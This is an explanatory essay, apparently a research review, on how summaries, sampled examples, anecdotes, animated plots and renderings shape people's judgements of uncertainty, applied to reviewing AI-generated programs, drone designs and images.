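Professionals who discuss the risks of birth were only slightly better than the other group at basic probability questions, and a quarter of them got at least one wrong. Both groups liked the same icon array best. This suggests that knowing a subject well does not make someone much better at reading numbers about it. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't assume that an excellent programmer will also be good at interpreting failure rates.

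The survey can't show whether the display that professionals understand best differs from the one that parents understand best. Its 87 professionals were spread over seven formats, which left only about 12 for each. Almost everyone also did well with every format, and 86% of participants had been to university, so differences in skill could have had little effect on the results. Bradley and colleagues had too few people with low scores to test whether numeracy changed the effect of the format.

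The displays did make a difference in one comparison, where participants had to say whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was larger. Of those who saw icon arrays of ten people, 15% got it wrong, compared with 2% of those who saw arrays of 100. This is probably because a ten-person array can show 2 in 100 only by colouring a fifth of one person. People who had answered none or only two of the numeracy questions correctly still tended to prefer the ten-person array, although they compared risks less well with it. There were few such people, but their preference fits the results from Granada.

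### A precise average is not a predictable outcome

Economists should be much better than midwives at reading statistics, since many of them produce statistics for a living. In *The illusion of predictability*, Soyer and Hogarth (2012) asked 257 academic economists to interpret a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. An earlier version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the details.

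The economists read about a costly action X and a payoff Y. From 1,000 observations, the regression had produced the line Y = 0.32 + 1.001X. The estimate of the slope was very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067. Individual payoffs, however, were scattered widely around the line, with a standard deviation of about 29. One question asked how large X must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The line must then be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

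0.32 + 1.001X = 1.645 × 29, which gives X ≈ 47.

Another question asked for the chance that a person with X = 1 gets a payoff above 0.936. The line predicts a payoff of about 1.3 for this person. Payoffs vary by 29 either way, so the small gap between 1.3 and 0.936 hardly affects the chance, which is only about 51%.

Some economists saw the usual table of regression results. Others saw the table and a scatter plot (a chart with one dot for each observation), with the standard deviation printed below it. A third set saw only the scatter plot. For each display, half of the groups saw data with even more scatter, for which the correct answer to the question about X was about 82. The table below gives the percentage of economists who made a large mistake, defined as answering less than 10 to the question about X or more than 80% to the question about the payoff.

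| Display | X too low: less scatter | X too low: more scatter | Chance too high: less scatter | Chance too high: more scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 72% | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Table and scatter plot | 61% | 41% | 63% | 49% |
| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% | 9% | 7% |

Most economists who saw the table treated the precision of the slope as if it applied to each person's payoff. Adding a scatter plot helped somewhat when the data had more scatter, but around half of the economists still made the mistake, even though the standard deviation they needed was on the page. Removing the table and leaving only the scatter plot almost eliminated the mistake. The economists probably relied on the table because they normally look there for uncertainty, and used the plot only when they had no table.

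Senior economists did little better than the rest. Among the economists who saw the table, with or without the plot, 35% answered accurately, compared with 38% of full professors. How often people used regression in their work also made little difference, with 42% of those who always used it answering accurately and 38% of those who never did. Specialists in statistics and econometricians did better, at seven out of 11 and 51% respectively. Training in the particular kind of reasoning the task required seems to have helped more than general experience with regression results.

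Only 9% of the invited economists completed the survey, so they may not be typical, and they may have answered carelessly because they weren't paid. Neither problem explains why the mistakes almost disappeared without the table. The choice of questions matters, though, because they were all about individual payoffs, which the scatter plot shows directly. The table would have been more useful for finding the exact slope.

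Like the students in Granada, the economists were poor judges of which display helped them. Those who saw only the scatter plot finished faster and made far fewer mistakes, but most of them complained that they lacked the information to answer and were only guessing. Because of these complaints, Soyer and Hogarth decided against recommending the plot alone.

The same confusion could easily arise in AI review. Suppose a company scores 400 programs from each of two generators for quality, from 0 to 100. Generator A averages 70 and generator B averages 74, both with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of programs, or 15/√400 = 0.75. The 95% confidence intervals are about 68.5 to 71.5 for A and 72.5 to 75.5 for B. On a bar chart with these intervals, B looks like the clear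 winner. But if the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of A's programs score between about 41 and 99, and a random program from B beats a random program from A only about 57% of the time. B is almost certainly better on average, which is what matters for choosing a generator, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept one of B's programs without reading it has much less reason for confidence.

Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track university faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings displayed with the uncertainty in the average, the variation among individual outcomes, or both. Even highly trained experts could greatly overestimate a treatment's effect when they saw only the uncertainty in the average. Showing both led to more accurate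 perceptions. This result is more encouraging than the one for economists, who benefited little from a scatter plot added to the table. The difference may be that Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of information in a picture, whereas the economists could ignore the picture and rely on the familiar numbers.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which participants were willing to pay more for a treatment when they saw confidence intervals than when they saw prediction intervals, which mark the range where individual outcomes are likely to fall. Widening the axis range of the confidence-interval chart reduced this overvaluation, but less than switching to prediction intervals did. Similarly, a chart of benchmark scores whose axis runs only from 68 to 76 would make the gap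 between A and B look large.

Leaving out the spread can also change how people explain a difference. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) tested charts of social outcomes in experiments and found that people agreed more strongly with explanations that blamed a group's members for its results when the chart showed only averages than when it also showed how much individuals varied. Reviewers might similarly think one generator's programs are uniformly worse if they see only its average. A company can guard against this by plotting the individual scores behind each average, while keeping the average visible for anyone choosing between generators.

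## What changes when people see individual cases instead of a summary?

The scatter plot helped the economists because it showed individual observations. A review tool can also leave out the summary, so that reviewers learn how a model behaves by reading its outputs one after another. Suppose a model fails on 2% of tasks. One reviewer sees "2%" on a dashboard, and another reads 20 of the model's outputs. Psychologists call a choice based on the figure a decision from description and a choice based on the outputs a decision from experience. People often choose differently in the two situations even when the underlying probabilities are the same, which is known as the description–experience gap.

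### The gap and its size

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options, with real money at stake. In one problem, a student could either lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points.

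Half of the students read these probabilities on a screen, and the other half saw only two buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from that option, and students could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted. Among the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. The table includes three more of the six problems.

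| Gamble | Certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In all four of these problems, people who clicked gave less weight to the rare event. They gambled more often in two of the problems and less often in the other two, so clicking did not simply make them bolder. In the first two rows, the rare event is the 32-point outcome. In the last two, it is the 20% chance of getting nothing, which is bad for someone hoping to win 4 and good for someone facing a loss of 4.

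The first row is closest to AI review. The gamble is like using a model that usually costs nothing but occasionally makes an expensive mistake, and the certain loss is like paying someone to do the work by hand.

Only 25 students faced each problem in each format, so the percentages are imprecise. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets with more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices, and also found a gap, but a smaller one. The two formats differed by an average of 36 percentage points in the Haifa experiment, compared with 9.7 points in the meta-analysis when the researchers counted choices that seemed to neglect a rare event. The average gap in the meta-analysis was 13.4 points when they compared people's choices with the predictions of prospect theory, a standard model in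 which people give small stated probabilities too much weight.

The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, but only about 7.5 points when they chose between two gambles. If both options contain rare events, people may neglect both, and the effects can cancel out. When one option was guaranteed, the gap grew as the rare event became rarer. Paying people according to their choices did not shrink the gap.

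If these results carry over, reading outputs is more likely to distort a decision about whether to adopt a model than a choice between two models. A company deciding whether to replace a dependable manual process with a model is choosing between a nearly certain option and a gamble, whereas two models that both sometimes fail are both gambles.

### Rare failures that never turn up

The gap arises mainly because people stop looking before they have seen enough. The students in Haifa drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, or about seven from each button. Seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32, compared with the 12 or so expected from seven draws each.

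The outcomes the students happened to see had a large effect on their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

Small samples are right on average, but they understate a rare event more often than they overstate it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where the rare event has a 10% chance on each draw. About 285 of them will see the event exactly twice, which is the correct share. Another 392 will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more. The average is still correct because the people who see the event too often are off by more, on average, than those who see it too rarely.

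The imbalance is greater at a 2% failure rate. If reviewers each read 20 random outputs, 67% of them will see no failures and could conclude that the model is perfect. The other 33% will see a failure rate of 5% or more, so no reviewer will see the true rate.

If a model fails on a share p of tasks and the failures are independent, the chance that n random outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 2% failure rate and ten outputs, this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a reviewer has to read enough outputs to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05.

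| | Model fails 2% of the time | Model fails 5% of the time | Model fails 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure in 10 outputs | 82% | 60% | 43% |
| Chance of no failure in 20 outputs | 67% | 36% | 19% |
| Chance of no failure in 50 outputs | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | 149 | 59 | 36 |

Comparing two models this way is harder still. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 outputs from a model that fails 2% of the time and 20 from a model that fails 5% of the time. The worse model shows more failures about 50% of the time. The two tie about 35% of the time, usually because neither shows any failures, and the better model shows more failures about 14% of the time. A reviewer who picks the model with fewer failures and tosses a coin after a tie will choose correctly about 68% of the time. A reviewer who reads "2%" and "5%" can choose correctly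 every time. The reviewer would need to read roughly 230 outputs from each model for the worse one to show more failures 95% of the time.

Small samples also exaggerate differences. One failure in 20 outputs is 5%, so any difference the reviewer sees between these two models will be at least five points, although the true difference is three. In Wulff and colleagues' data, the average payoffs of two options typically differed by about 19% when people read the probabilities and by about 40% in the samples people drew. This exaggeration may be one reason people stop early, since it makes the choice look easy.

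Across the experiments in which people could decide how many outcomes to look at, they drew a median of 20 and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. They only had to click a button to see each outcome. A reviewer who has to read a whole program or a long summary each time will probably stop sooner.

Reading a few outputs can still rule out a very bad model. A model that fails on 26% of tasks would produce ten outputs in a row without a failure less than 5% of the time. Reviewers can be shown a failure rate only if somebody has already measured it on a large test. If nobody has, the reviewer's sample is the only evidence.

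### When the sample is fair

If small samples were the only cause, the gap would disappear when the cases people saw included rare events at their true rate. Researchers have looked for two other causes. People may give the most weight to the latest cases, which is called recency, and they may weigh the same evidence differently when it comes from experience rather than a summary.

Giving more weight to recent cases could make people neglect rare events even after a long search, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few cases. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used each half to predict the student's final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

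Later experiments gave mixed results, and the meta-analysis found a likely reason. Recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One explanation is that people stop when they see something decisive. Someone who stops right after a large loss and then avoids that option will seem to have given the last draw extra weight, when in fact that draw is why they stopped. Wulff and colleagues consider this plausible but not proven, and say that stopping rules alone cannot explain why people neglect rare events. A company could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many outputs each reviewer will read.

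To test the third cause, they looked only at trials in which the outcomes a person had drawn came close to the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials. This suggests that people treat the same frequencies differently when they have drawn the cases themselves. But researchers disagree about whether people give too little or too much weight to rare events they have experienced. In a list of the published analyses, 12 report too little weight and 14 too much.

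An experiment with 198 people at the University of Nottingham, published in 2022, was designed to separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Participants compared sums of money with gambles on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. One group read the percentages of each colour. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knowing that this was the whole deck, and kept a record of them on the screen. This gave them the same information as the first group in a different form. A third group did the same without the record. A fourth group had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck. A fifth group turned over only 18 cards.

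The overall gap was 9.4 percentage points, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. The three groups that turned over the whole deck did not differ reliably from the group that read percentages. The group with 18 cards did differ, mainly when the rare colour had turned up less often than expected. The researchers concluded that biased samples were the most important cause. But the gap grew a little with each change, and with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects of memory or uncertainty.

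Even an unbiased sample contains less information than a stated probability. Someone who reads "5%" can take the failure rate as known, while someone who reads "1 failure in 20 outputs" has to estimate it. Two other experiments from 2022, with 214 students and 299 online workers, measured the effect of this difference. Participants drew samples themselves, saw a record of a sample somebody else had drawn, or saw the same proportions stated as probabilities. About a third of the gap between the first and last groups arose between the record and the stated probabilities, where participants drew nothing themselves. The rest arose between drawing a sample and seeing a record of one, but this part was not statistically reliable in every analysis, so the split is approximate.

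Part of the gap may therefore be good reasoning. With the penalties used earlier, the break-even failure rate is 1/11, so a reviewer who knows that the rate is 5% should accept. Suppose another reviewer starts with no idea of the rate, treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees one failure in 20 outputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next program is faulty is

(1 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/11,

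which is exactly the break-even rate. This reviewer has no reason to prefer accepting to rejecting, even though the observed failure rate is 5%. Most reviewers would start with a better idea of the rate than that, and the right answer would then move closer to accepting. But "5%" and "1 in 20 of the outputs we tried" can still justify different decisions, so a review tool should print the number of tests beside the percentage.

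People also use their samples fairly well. When they had seen every possible outcome, they chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time, while people who read the probabilities chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of experience, because small samples exaggerate the differences between options and make the better one easier to spot. In trials where samples matched the stated probabilities, the advantage shrank to about six percentage points.

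### Stories beside statistics

A review tool is more likely to show examples alongside a failure rate than instead of it. The closest parallel in health research is an anecdote presented with a statistic, such as a leaflet that lists the chance of headaches as 5% and then describes two patients who had them.

Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that such anecdotes make a side effect seem more likely. Three findings support this, and the effect grows as more of the anecdotes describe bad outcomes. In a fourth experiment, on the risk of disease, adding anecdotes made no difference. None of these experiments measured whether people became more worried.

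Anecdotes can also change what people intend to do. The same review covers two experiments by Betsch and colleagues in which stories strongly affected people's intentions. Stories had no such effect in an experiment on recreational drugs, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about drugs. A less credible experiment also showed no effect.

These results show that stories influence people's judgments, but not that they make those judgments worse. As the review points out, there is no correct answer to how large a 5% chance should feel. Someone who had dismissed a 5% risk might judge it better after reading about a patient. But if two leaflets give the same 5% rate and readers of the one with more bad stories think the side effect is more likely, the number of stories has affected at least one group's estimate. Readers already have the rate, and extra stories chosen by the leaflet's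 writer add no information about it.

*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a meta-analysis by Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), found that statistics tended to persuade people more when they had little emotional involvement in the issue. Anecdotes tended to persuade them more when the issue was emotional, for example because it involved a severe threat or their own health. Most of this research concerns health and persuasion, not the quality of software, so applying it to AI outputs is an extrapolation. It suggests that a reviewer who compares spreadsheet formulas would probably pay more attention to the failure rate, but that a single alarming answer from a medical chatbot could easily outweigh the failure rate.

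### Random examples and chosen ones

People who saw individual cases gave rare events too little weight in the gap experiments, but thought them more likely in the anecdote experiments. This difference is mostly due to how the cases reached them. In Haifa, each click drew a case at random, so people usually didn't see the rare event, whereas the writer of a leaflet shows it to every reader.

The experiment by Fraenkel and colleagues described earlier supports this explanation. Its slide show of affected and unaffected people made the condition seem no more likely or worrying than an ordinary icon array did. Including the unaffected people may have prevented the effect that anecdotes have, but one experiment of moderate quality cannot establish that.

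How much a reviewer can learn about a model's failure rate from examples depends on whether they are random, meaning that every output had the same chance of appearing. Suppose a reviewer sees ten good outputs. If they are random, they are strong evidence of a low failure rate, because a model that fails 2% of the time is about 7.6 times as likely to produce ten good outputs as one that fails 20% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the supplier picked them for a gallery, the reviewer learns how good the model's best outputs are but almost nothing about its failure rate, because both models produce enough good outputs to fill a gallery.

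Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. The automatic checker in the earlier example flags half of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. If a generator fails 2% of the time, 1,000 of its programs include 20 faulty ones and 980 sound ones, and the checker flags 10 of the faulty ones and 49 of the sound ones. A reviewer who reads only flagged programs will find that 10 in 59 are faulty, or about 17%, which is more than eight times the true failure rate. A reviewer who thinks these programs are a random sample will greatly overestimate the failure rate, though one who knows how the checker works can allow for the selection.

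Choosing which examples to show can still save reviewers a lot of reading. To find ten failures from a generator that fails 2% of the time, a reviewer would have to read about 500 random outputs. A tool that has already identified the failures can show ten immediately. If a quarter of all failures silently drop the last row of a customer table, ten random failures will include at least one of these about 94% of the time. Reading failures is an efficient way to learn what goes wrong, as long as the reviewer doesn't also use them to judge how often it goes wrong.

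The tool should therefore show where its examples came from. A label such as "Ten of the 20 failures we found in 1,000 outputs" gives the reviewer the failure rate and shows how the examples were selected. People may not make full use of such a label, though. The readers of the health leaflets were given the correct rate, and the anecdotes still affected their estimates.

### Simulated experience

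The strongest evidence for showing individual cases comes from problems in which the summary is hard to understand. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) studied such problems in two experiments. In the first, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability questions, with and without a simulator that produced one possible outcome at a time and let them watch the outcomes accumulate. In the second, participants interpreted a regression to make investment decisions.

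In both experiments, even people with little knowledge of statistics gave accurate answers after using the simulator. Many also preferred it to a description, a better reception than the economists gave the scatter plot.

The economists' problem shows why a simulator can help. Most of those who saw the regression table thought that a precisely estimated slope meant a predictable payoff. A simulator for X = 1 would draw payoffs one at a time from a distribution with an average of about 1.3 and a standard deviation of 29, so nearly half of them would be negative. Someone who watched 20 draws would almost certainly notice this, even without knowing what a standard deviation is.

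Simulation works here because the event that matters is common. Twenty draws are enough to notice something that happens half the time, but far too few for something that happens 2% of the time. A simulator can easily produce thousands of draws, but people still have to watch them. Hogarth and Soyer also limit their claim to "kind" experience, in which the cases are a fair sample of what the person needs to know, so a supplier's gallery would not qualify.

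### Hypothetical outcome plots

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from a distribution, so the viewer doesn't have to click for each draw. For generators A and B, whose programs average 70 and 74 points for quality, each frame would show one possible score for each generator. Both markers would jump up and down from frame to frame, and B would be above A in somewhat more than half of the frames.

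Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), who introduced the name, compared these plots with two kinds of static chart, error bars (lines that mark a range around an average) and violin plots (shapes that are wider where values are more common). People were about equally accurate with all three on most questions about a single quantity, but they were much more accurate with the animated plots on questions about two or three quantities, such as how often one is larger than another.

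With the animation, the viewer only has to estimate the share of frames in which B is higher. To get the same answer from error bars, the viewer has to combine two distributions, which few people can do by looking at a chart. Reaching the 57% given earlier would require the average difference of 4 points and the standard deviation of that difference, 15 × √2 ≈ 21 points.

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) tested a more practical task in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*. Participants saw a series of data points and decided which of two underlying trends had produced it, using either animated plots of the two trends or static charts as a guide. With the animated plots, people could identify the right trend from weaker evidence.

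These results look better than those from health research, where animated charts mostly failed to help. But most of the health experiments were about single probabilities, and Hullman, Resnick and Adar also found little advantage for single quantities. Animation seems to help when people need to know how two uncertain quantities compare from case to case. Like any sample, it shows rare events poorly. At two frames a second, a 2% failure would appear about once every 25 seconds, and a viewer who stopped watching after ten seconds would miss it about two thirds of the time.

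Simulated draws are a kind of chart, though they may look like examples. The computer generates them from an estimated distribution, so they contain no more information than the average and the spread. A simulated score of 41 can show a reviewer that some of generator B's programs are poor, but the reviewer has to open a real program to find the missing row in the customer table.

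## Do reviewers choose better AI-generated designs from data or from renderings?

An AI system can generate thousands of drone designs, far more than anyone could build and test. It can also provide a rendering and simulated performance data for each one. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested which of the two helps people pick the best drone. Their experiment is closer to AI review than the medical experiments are, because people chose among real AI outputs.

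### The drone experiment

The 156 main participants were students at a US university. Of these, 29 flew drones as a hobby and 127 were taking an engineering design course. Each person worked on three problems, with 2, 8 and 16 drones to choose from. In one problem, a fire department needed a drone to monitor wildfires. It had to hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg, climb fast and stay steady in crosswinds.

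For each problem, participants chose a drone three times, once from renderings alone, once from data alone and once from both. The data sheet gave seven figures, including hover time, maximum lift and total cost. It also had spider plots, which have one axis for each measure, all starting from the same centre. "Data" here means numbers and charts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

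To decide which drone was best, Xu and colleagues put the designs through a flight simulator and ranked them with a method called TOPSIS. It imagines an ideal drone, with the best value in the set on every measure, and a worst drone, with the worst value on every measure. Each real drone then gets the score

distance from worst / (distance from ideal + distance from worst),

so a drone close to the ideal scores near 1. The ranking gave equal weight to hover time, maximum thrust, effective lift and total cost. The table shows how often people chose the top-ranked drone.

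| Group | Drones to choose from | Picking at random | Renderings | Data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 2 | 50% | 14% | 93% | 59% |
| Hobbyists | 8 | 12.5% | 3% | 45% | 17% |
| Hobbyists | 16 | 6% | 0% | 34% | 17% |
| Engineering students | 2 | 50% | 10% | 98% | 66% |
| Engineering students | 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 47% | 34% |
| Engineering students | 16 | 6% | 1% | 43% | 27% |

In every problem, both groups did best with data alone and worst with renderings alone. Among the engineering students, the display accounted for 54% of the variation in accuracy with two drones, 19% with eight and 17% with sixteen.

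Cohen's d measures the size of a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the engineering students, the advantage of data over renderings was 2.31 with two drones, 0.90 with eight and 0.83 with sixteen. The advantage of data alone over data and renderings together was smaller, at 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30. For the hobbyists, this second advantage was 0.71, 0.52 and 0.37, and the last was not statistically significant.

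The drop from data to both is more surprising than the poor results with renderings alone. People who saw both had all the information on the data sheet, and they could have ignored the pictures. (In the medical experiment with mixed formats, by contrast, each option appeared in only one format.)

### A preference for normal-looking drones

Engineering students who saw only renderings did worse than chance. Only one of the 127 picked the best of the eight drones, whereas about 16 would have done so by picking at random. The renderings must have made students less likely to pick the best drone, because uninformative pictures would have left accuracy close to chance.

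Xu and colleagues call a drone conventional if its propellers are symmetrical around the body and everything sits on one plane. None of the three top-ranked drones was conventional. The next table, calculated from the published choices, shows how often people picked a conventional drone. It includes four aerospace professionals who took the same survey.

| Drones to choose from | Conventional drones among them | Renderings | Data | Both |
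|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 3% | 36% |
| 8 | 3 | 82% | 34% | 44% |
| 16 | 5 | 89% | 11% | 46% |

The effect was clearest in the two-drone problem. The odd-looking drone could hover longer than the conventional one (429 seconds vs. 212) and lift more (50 kg vs. 27 kg), and it cost less ($657 vs. $845). With data alone, 155 of the 160 people chose the odd-looking drone. When they also saw the renderings, 55 of those 155 switched to the conventional one, and only two people switched the other way.

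People who saw both renderings and data still used the data. In the eight-drone problem, 41% of those who saw only renderings chose a conventional drone that was the most expensive of the eight. Among those who also saw the data, only 3% chose it, and the most popular choice was the conventional drone with the longest hover time. Many people seem to have used appearance to rule drones out and data to choose among the rest. One student immediately ruled out three asymmetrical drones, believing that symmetry has a big effect on hover time. The data sheet lists hover time, so reviewers who have it don't need to guess from a drone's shape.

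All three winning designs looked unusual, so a preference for conventional drones was bound to lower accuracy. If the winners had looked conventional, the same preference would have raised accuracy, and renderings might have seemed helpful. The experiment had plenty of participants but only three winning designs, so how far the result generalises depends on whether the best AI-generated drones tend to look unusual. Researchers could check this by comparing the simulated performance of conventional and unusual drones in AircraftVerse, the large dataset that supplied the designs.

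### Was the top-ranked drone really the best?

The data sheet included most of the measures used to rank the drones. It listed hover time and cost, as well as the two figures needed to calculate effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own mass. Only maximum thrust was missing. The data-only task was therefore close to a test of whether people could work out a ranking from the figures used to make it. Because the ranking used no other measures, a rendering could not improve anyone's score by revealing something else about a drone.

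But the instructions asked people to consider things the ranking did not measure, such as whether the wildfire drone could cope with crosswinds. They also warned that the designs might not work in real life and told people to think about factors the simulation might have missed. Someone who followed this advice and rejected the top-ranked drone because it looked unstable would have been counted as wrong.

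One of the aerospace professionals recognised the top-ranked drone among the eight from its figures, but pointed out possible flaws in its design and chose one that looked more reliable. In the two-drone problem, all four professionals chose the top-ranked drone when they had only data, but just one did after also seeing the renderings. With eight drones, the number who chose the top-ranked one fell from three to none. Four people are too few to show whether professionals differ from students, but the drop could reflect expertise as easily as bias.

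Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that renderings may reveal problems the simulator leaves out, such as a drone being hard to service or flying badly in crosswinds. If so, some of the choices scored as wrong were right. The experiment can't distinguish this from a bias towards familiar shapes. To tell them apart, somebody would have to build and fly the drones, or at least simulate the missing factors.

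The equal weights are also questionable. The three problems had different priorities, such as low cost or low maintenance, but the ranking used the same weights for all of them. It also included both thrust and effective lift, so it counted lifting power roughly twice. Neither issue affects the result for the two-drone problem, because the winner there was better on all four measures.

With the sixteen drones, the weighting affects which one ranks first. The top-ranked drone could lift 241 kg and hover for 238 seconds, and it cost $1,584. The conventional drone that gained the most support when renderings were added could lift 154 kg and hover for 194 seconds, but it cost $806. TOPSIS ranks the conventional drone first if it counts lift once and gives cost double weight. A buyer who needed to carry 10 kg of cameras might well prefer that drone.

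Xu and colleagues also say that 21 people switched from a better-performing but odd-looking drone to this conventional one. The odd-looking drone hovered 15 seconds longer and cost $160 less, but it could lift only 66 kg, less than half as much as the conventional one, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

For the larger sets, an independent panel could have avoided such disputes by fixing the weights for each problem before anyone took the survey.

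### The order of the displays

Xu and colleagues varied the order of the problems and found that it made no difference to accuracy. They do not report varying the order of the displays, which they describe as consecutive questions with renderings first, data second and both last. If everyone saw them in that order, people had already answered each problem twice before seeing the combined display.

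Practice should have helped them by then, so the experiment may understate how well people do with both displays. But the order could also have lowered accuracy. People who see the same problem a third time, now with pictures next to the data, may assume the pictures are supposed to change the answer. They may also have wanted to be consistent with their first choice, especially since the survey asked them to explain each choice in writing.

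Some people could have switched to the conventional drone to stay consistent with their first answer. According to the published figures, only 17 of the 160 people chose the better drone in the two-drone problem when they saw renderings alone, so at least 38 of the 55 who later switched to the conventional drone were returning to their first choice. They may have preferred to stick to their original answer, or they may have reacted to the picture in the same way both times.

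The order in which reviewers saw the displays can't explain the gap between renderings and data, since practice would not raise accuracy from 10% to 98%. Order could explain part of the smaller gap between data alone and data with renderings. A new experiment could settle this by showing each display to a separate group of reviewers.

### Two, eight or sixteen drones

Xu and colleagues also conclude that a large number of options overwhelms people. Accuracy did fall as the number of drones rose, but each number came with a different problem and different drones. Lucky guesses also become rarer as the number of options grows. Suppose a share k of people can identify the best of n drones and everyone else picks at random. Then

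accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n.

For the engineering students who had only the data, k is about 95% with two drones and about 40% with either eight or sixteen. By this rough measure, going from eight drones to sixteen made no difference.

The fall between two and eight drones may have more to do with trade-offs than with the number of options. In the two-drone problem, one drone was better on everything that counted. In the other two problems, people had to decide how much extra lift or hover time was worth, and nobody had told them how much importance to give each factor. An experimenter could test the effect of the number of options by giving people the same problem with different numbers of inferior drones added.

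### When appearance is part of the goal

A rescue drone's appearance matters only if it shows something about how the drone will fly. Buyers of a chair or a phone stand also care about appearance for its own sake, and they can't learn from performance data whether they will like how it looks.

In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) studied designs made with topology optimisation, in which a computer decides where to place a given amount of material to make an object as stiff as possible. A designer asked for a phone stand and a beam with branches like a tree. AI agents tried to produce these designs by changing the optimiser's settings over four rounds of revision, and they repeated the process ten times for each object.

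The optimiser could calculate a design's stiffness but not how tree-like it looked, so an AI judge scored renderings of the designs from 1 to 5 for branching and visual complexity. Four people then rated the same designs using the same instructions.

The table compares their ratings. Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The ranges cover the different pairs of people.

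| | Phone stand: AI judge and people | Phone stand: two people | Beam: AI judge and people | Beam: two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32% | 40–66% | 20% | 40–46% |
| Within one point | 72% | 84–96% | 68% | 80–98% |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.24–0.58 | −0.06 | 0.22–0.32 |

The average scores were much closer. The judge gave the phone stands an average of 3.04 and people gave them 3.15. For the beams, the averages were 3.00 and 2.97. But the judge agreed with people on individual beams no more often than chance would predict, so a company that compared only the averages would greatly overestimate how well the judge could replace human reviewers. One reason for the disagreement is that the judge mostly gave middling scores, while people were more willing to use 1 and 5.

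Stewart and colleagues suggest that the judge could act as a fifth rater for the phone stands. That seems optimistic, since the judge's kappa with each person was lower than the kappa between any two people. In one run, the judge also gave its highest score to a final design that the designer found disordered and did not accept. But the study had only four human raters, and the judge was a fairly small open model, Gemma-3-27B. A stronger model might agree with people more often.

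The human ratings are also imperfect, since two people gave the same beam the same score less than half the time. When reviewers disagree this much, a company that relies on one person's rating is partly measuring that person's taste.

### Can a metric replace looking at an image?

The drone experiment used a calculation to judge whether people had chosen well. In research on generated images, people usually say which images they prefer, and researchers instead check how well an automatic metric predicts those answers. This shows how closely the metric matches people's judgement, but not whether reviewers make better choices when they have the metric.

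*WeGenBench* (2026) compared metrics with human preferences for pairs of images generated from 2,000 prompts by 16 models. The best metric of how well an image matched its prompt ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. It was less good at predicting which of two images people would prefer, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer in *Generation Navigator* (2026) had a similar limit, agreeing with people on about 70% of image pairs, excluding ties.

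A metric can be better at ranking models than at choosing images because many of its errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer model B's image to model A's in 60% of pairs, and a metric agrees with them 75% of the time, whichever image they prefer. The metric will favour B in

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%

of pairs. Over 2,000 pairs, this is enough to rank B first almost every time. But a reviewer who used the metric to choose between two images would still pick the less popular one a quarter of the time.

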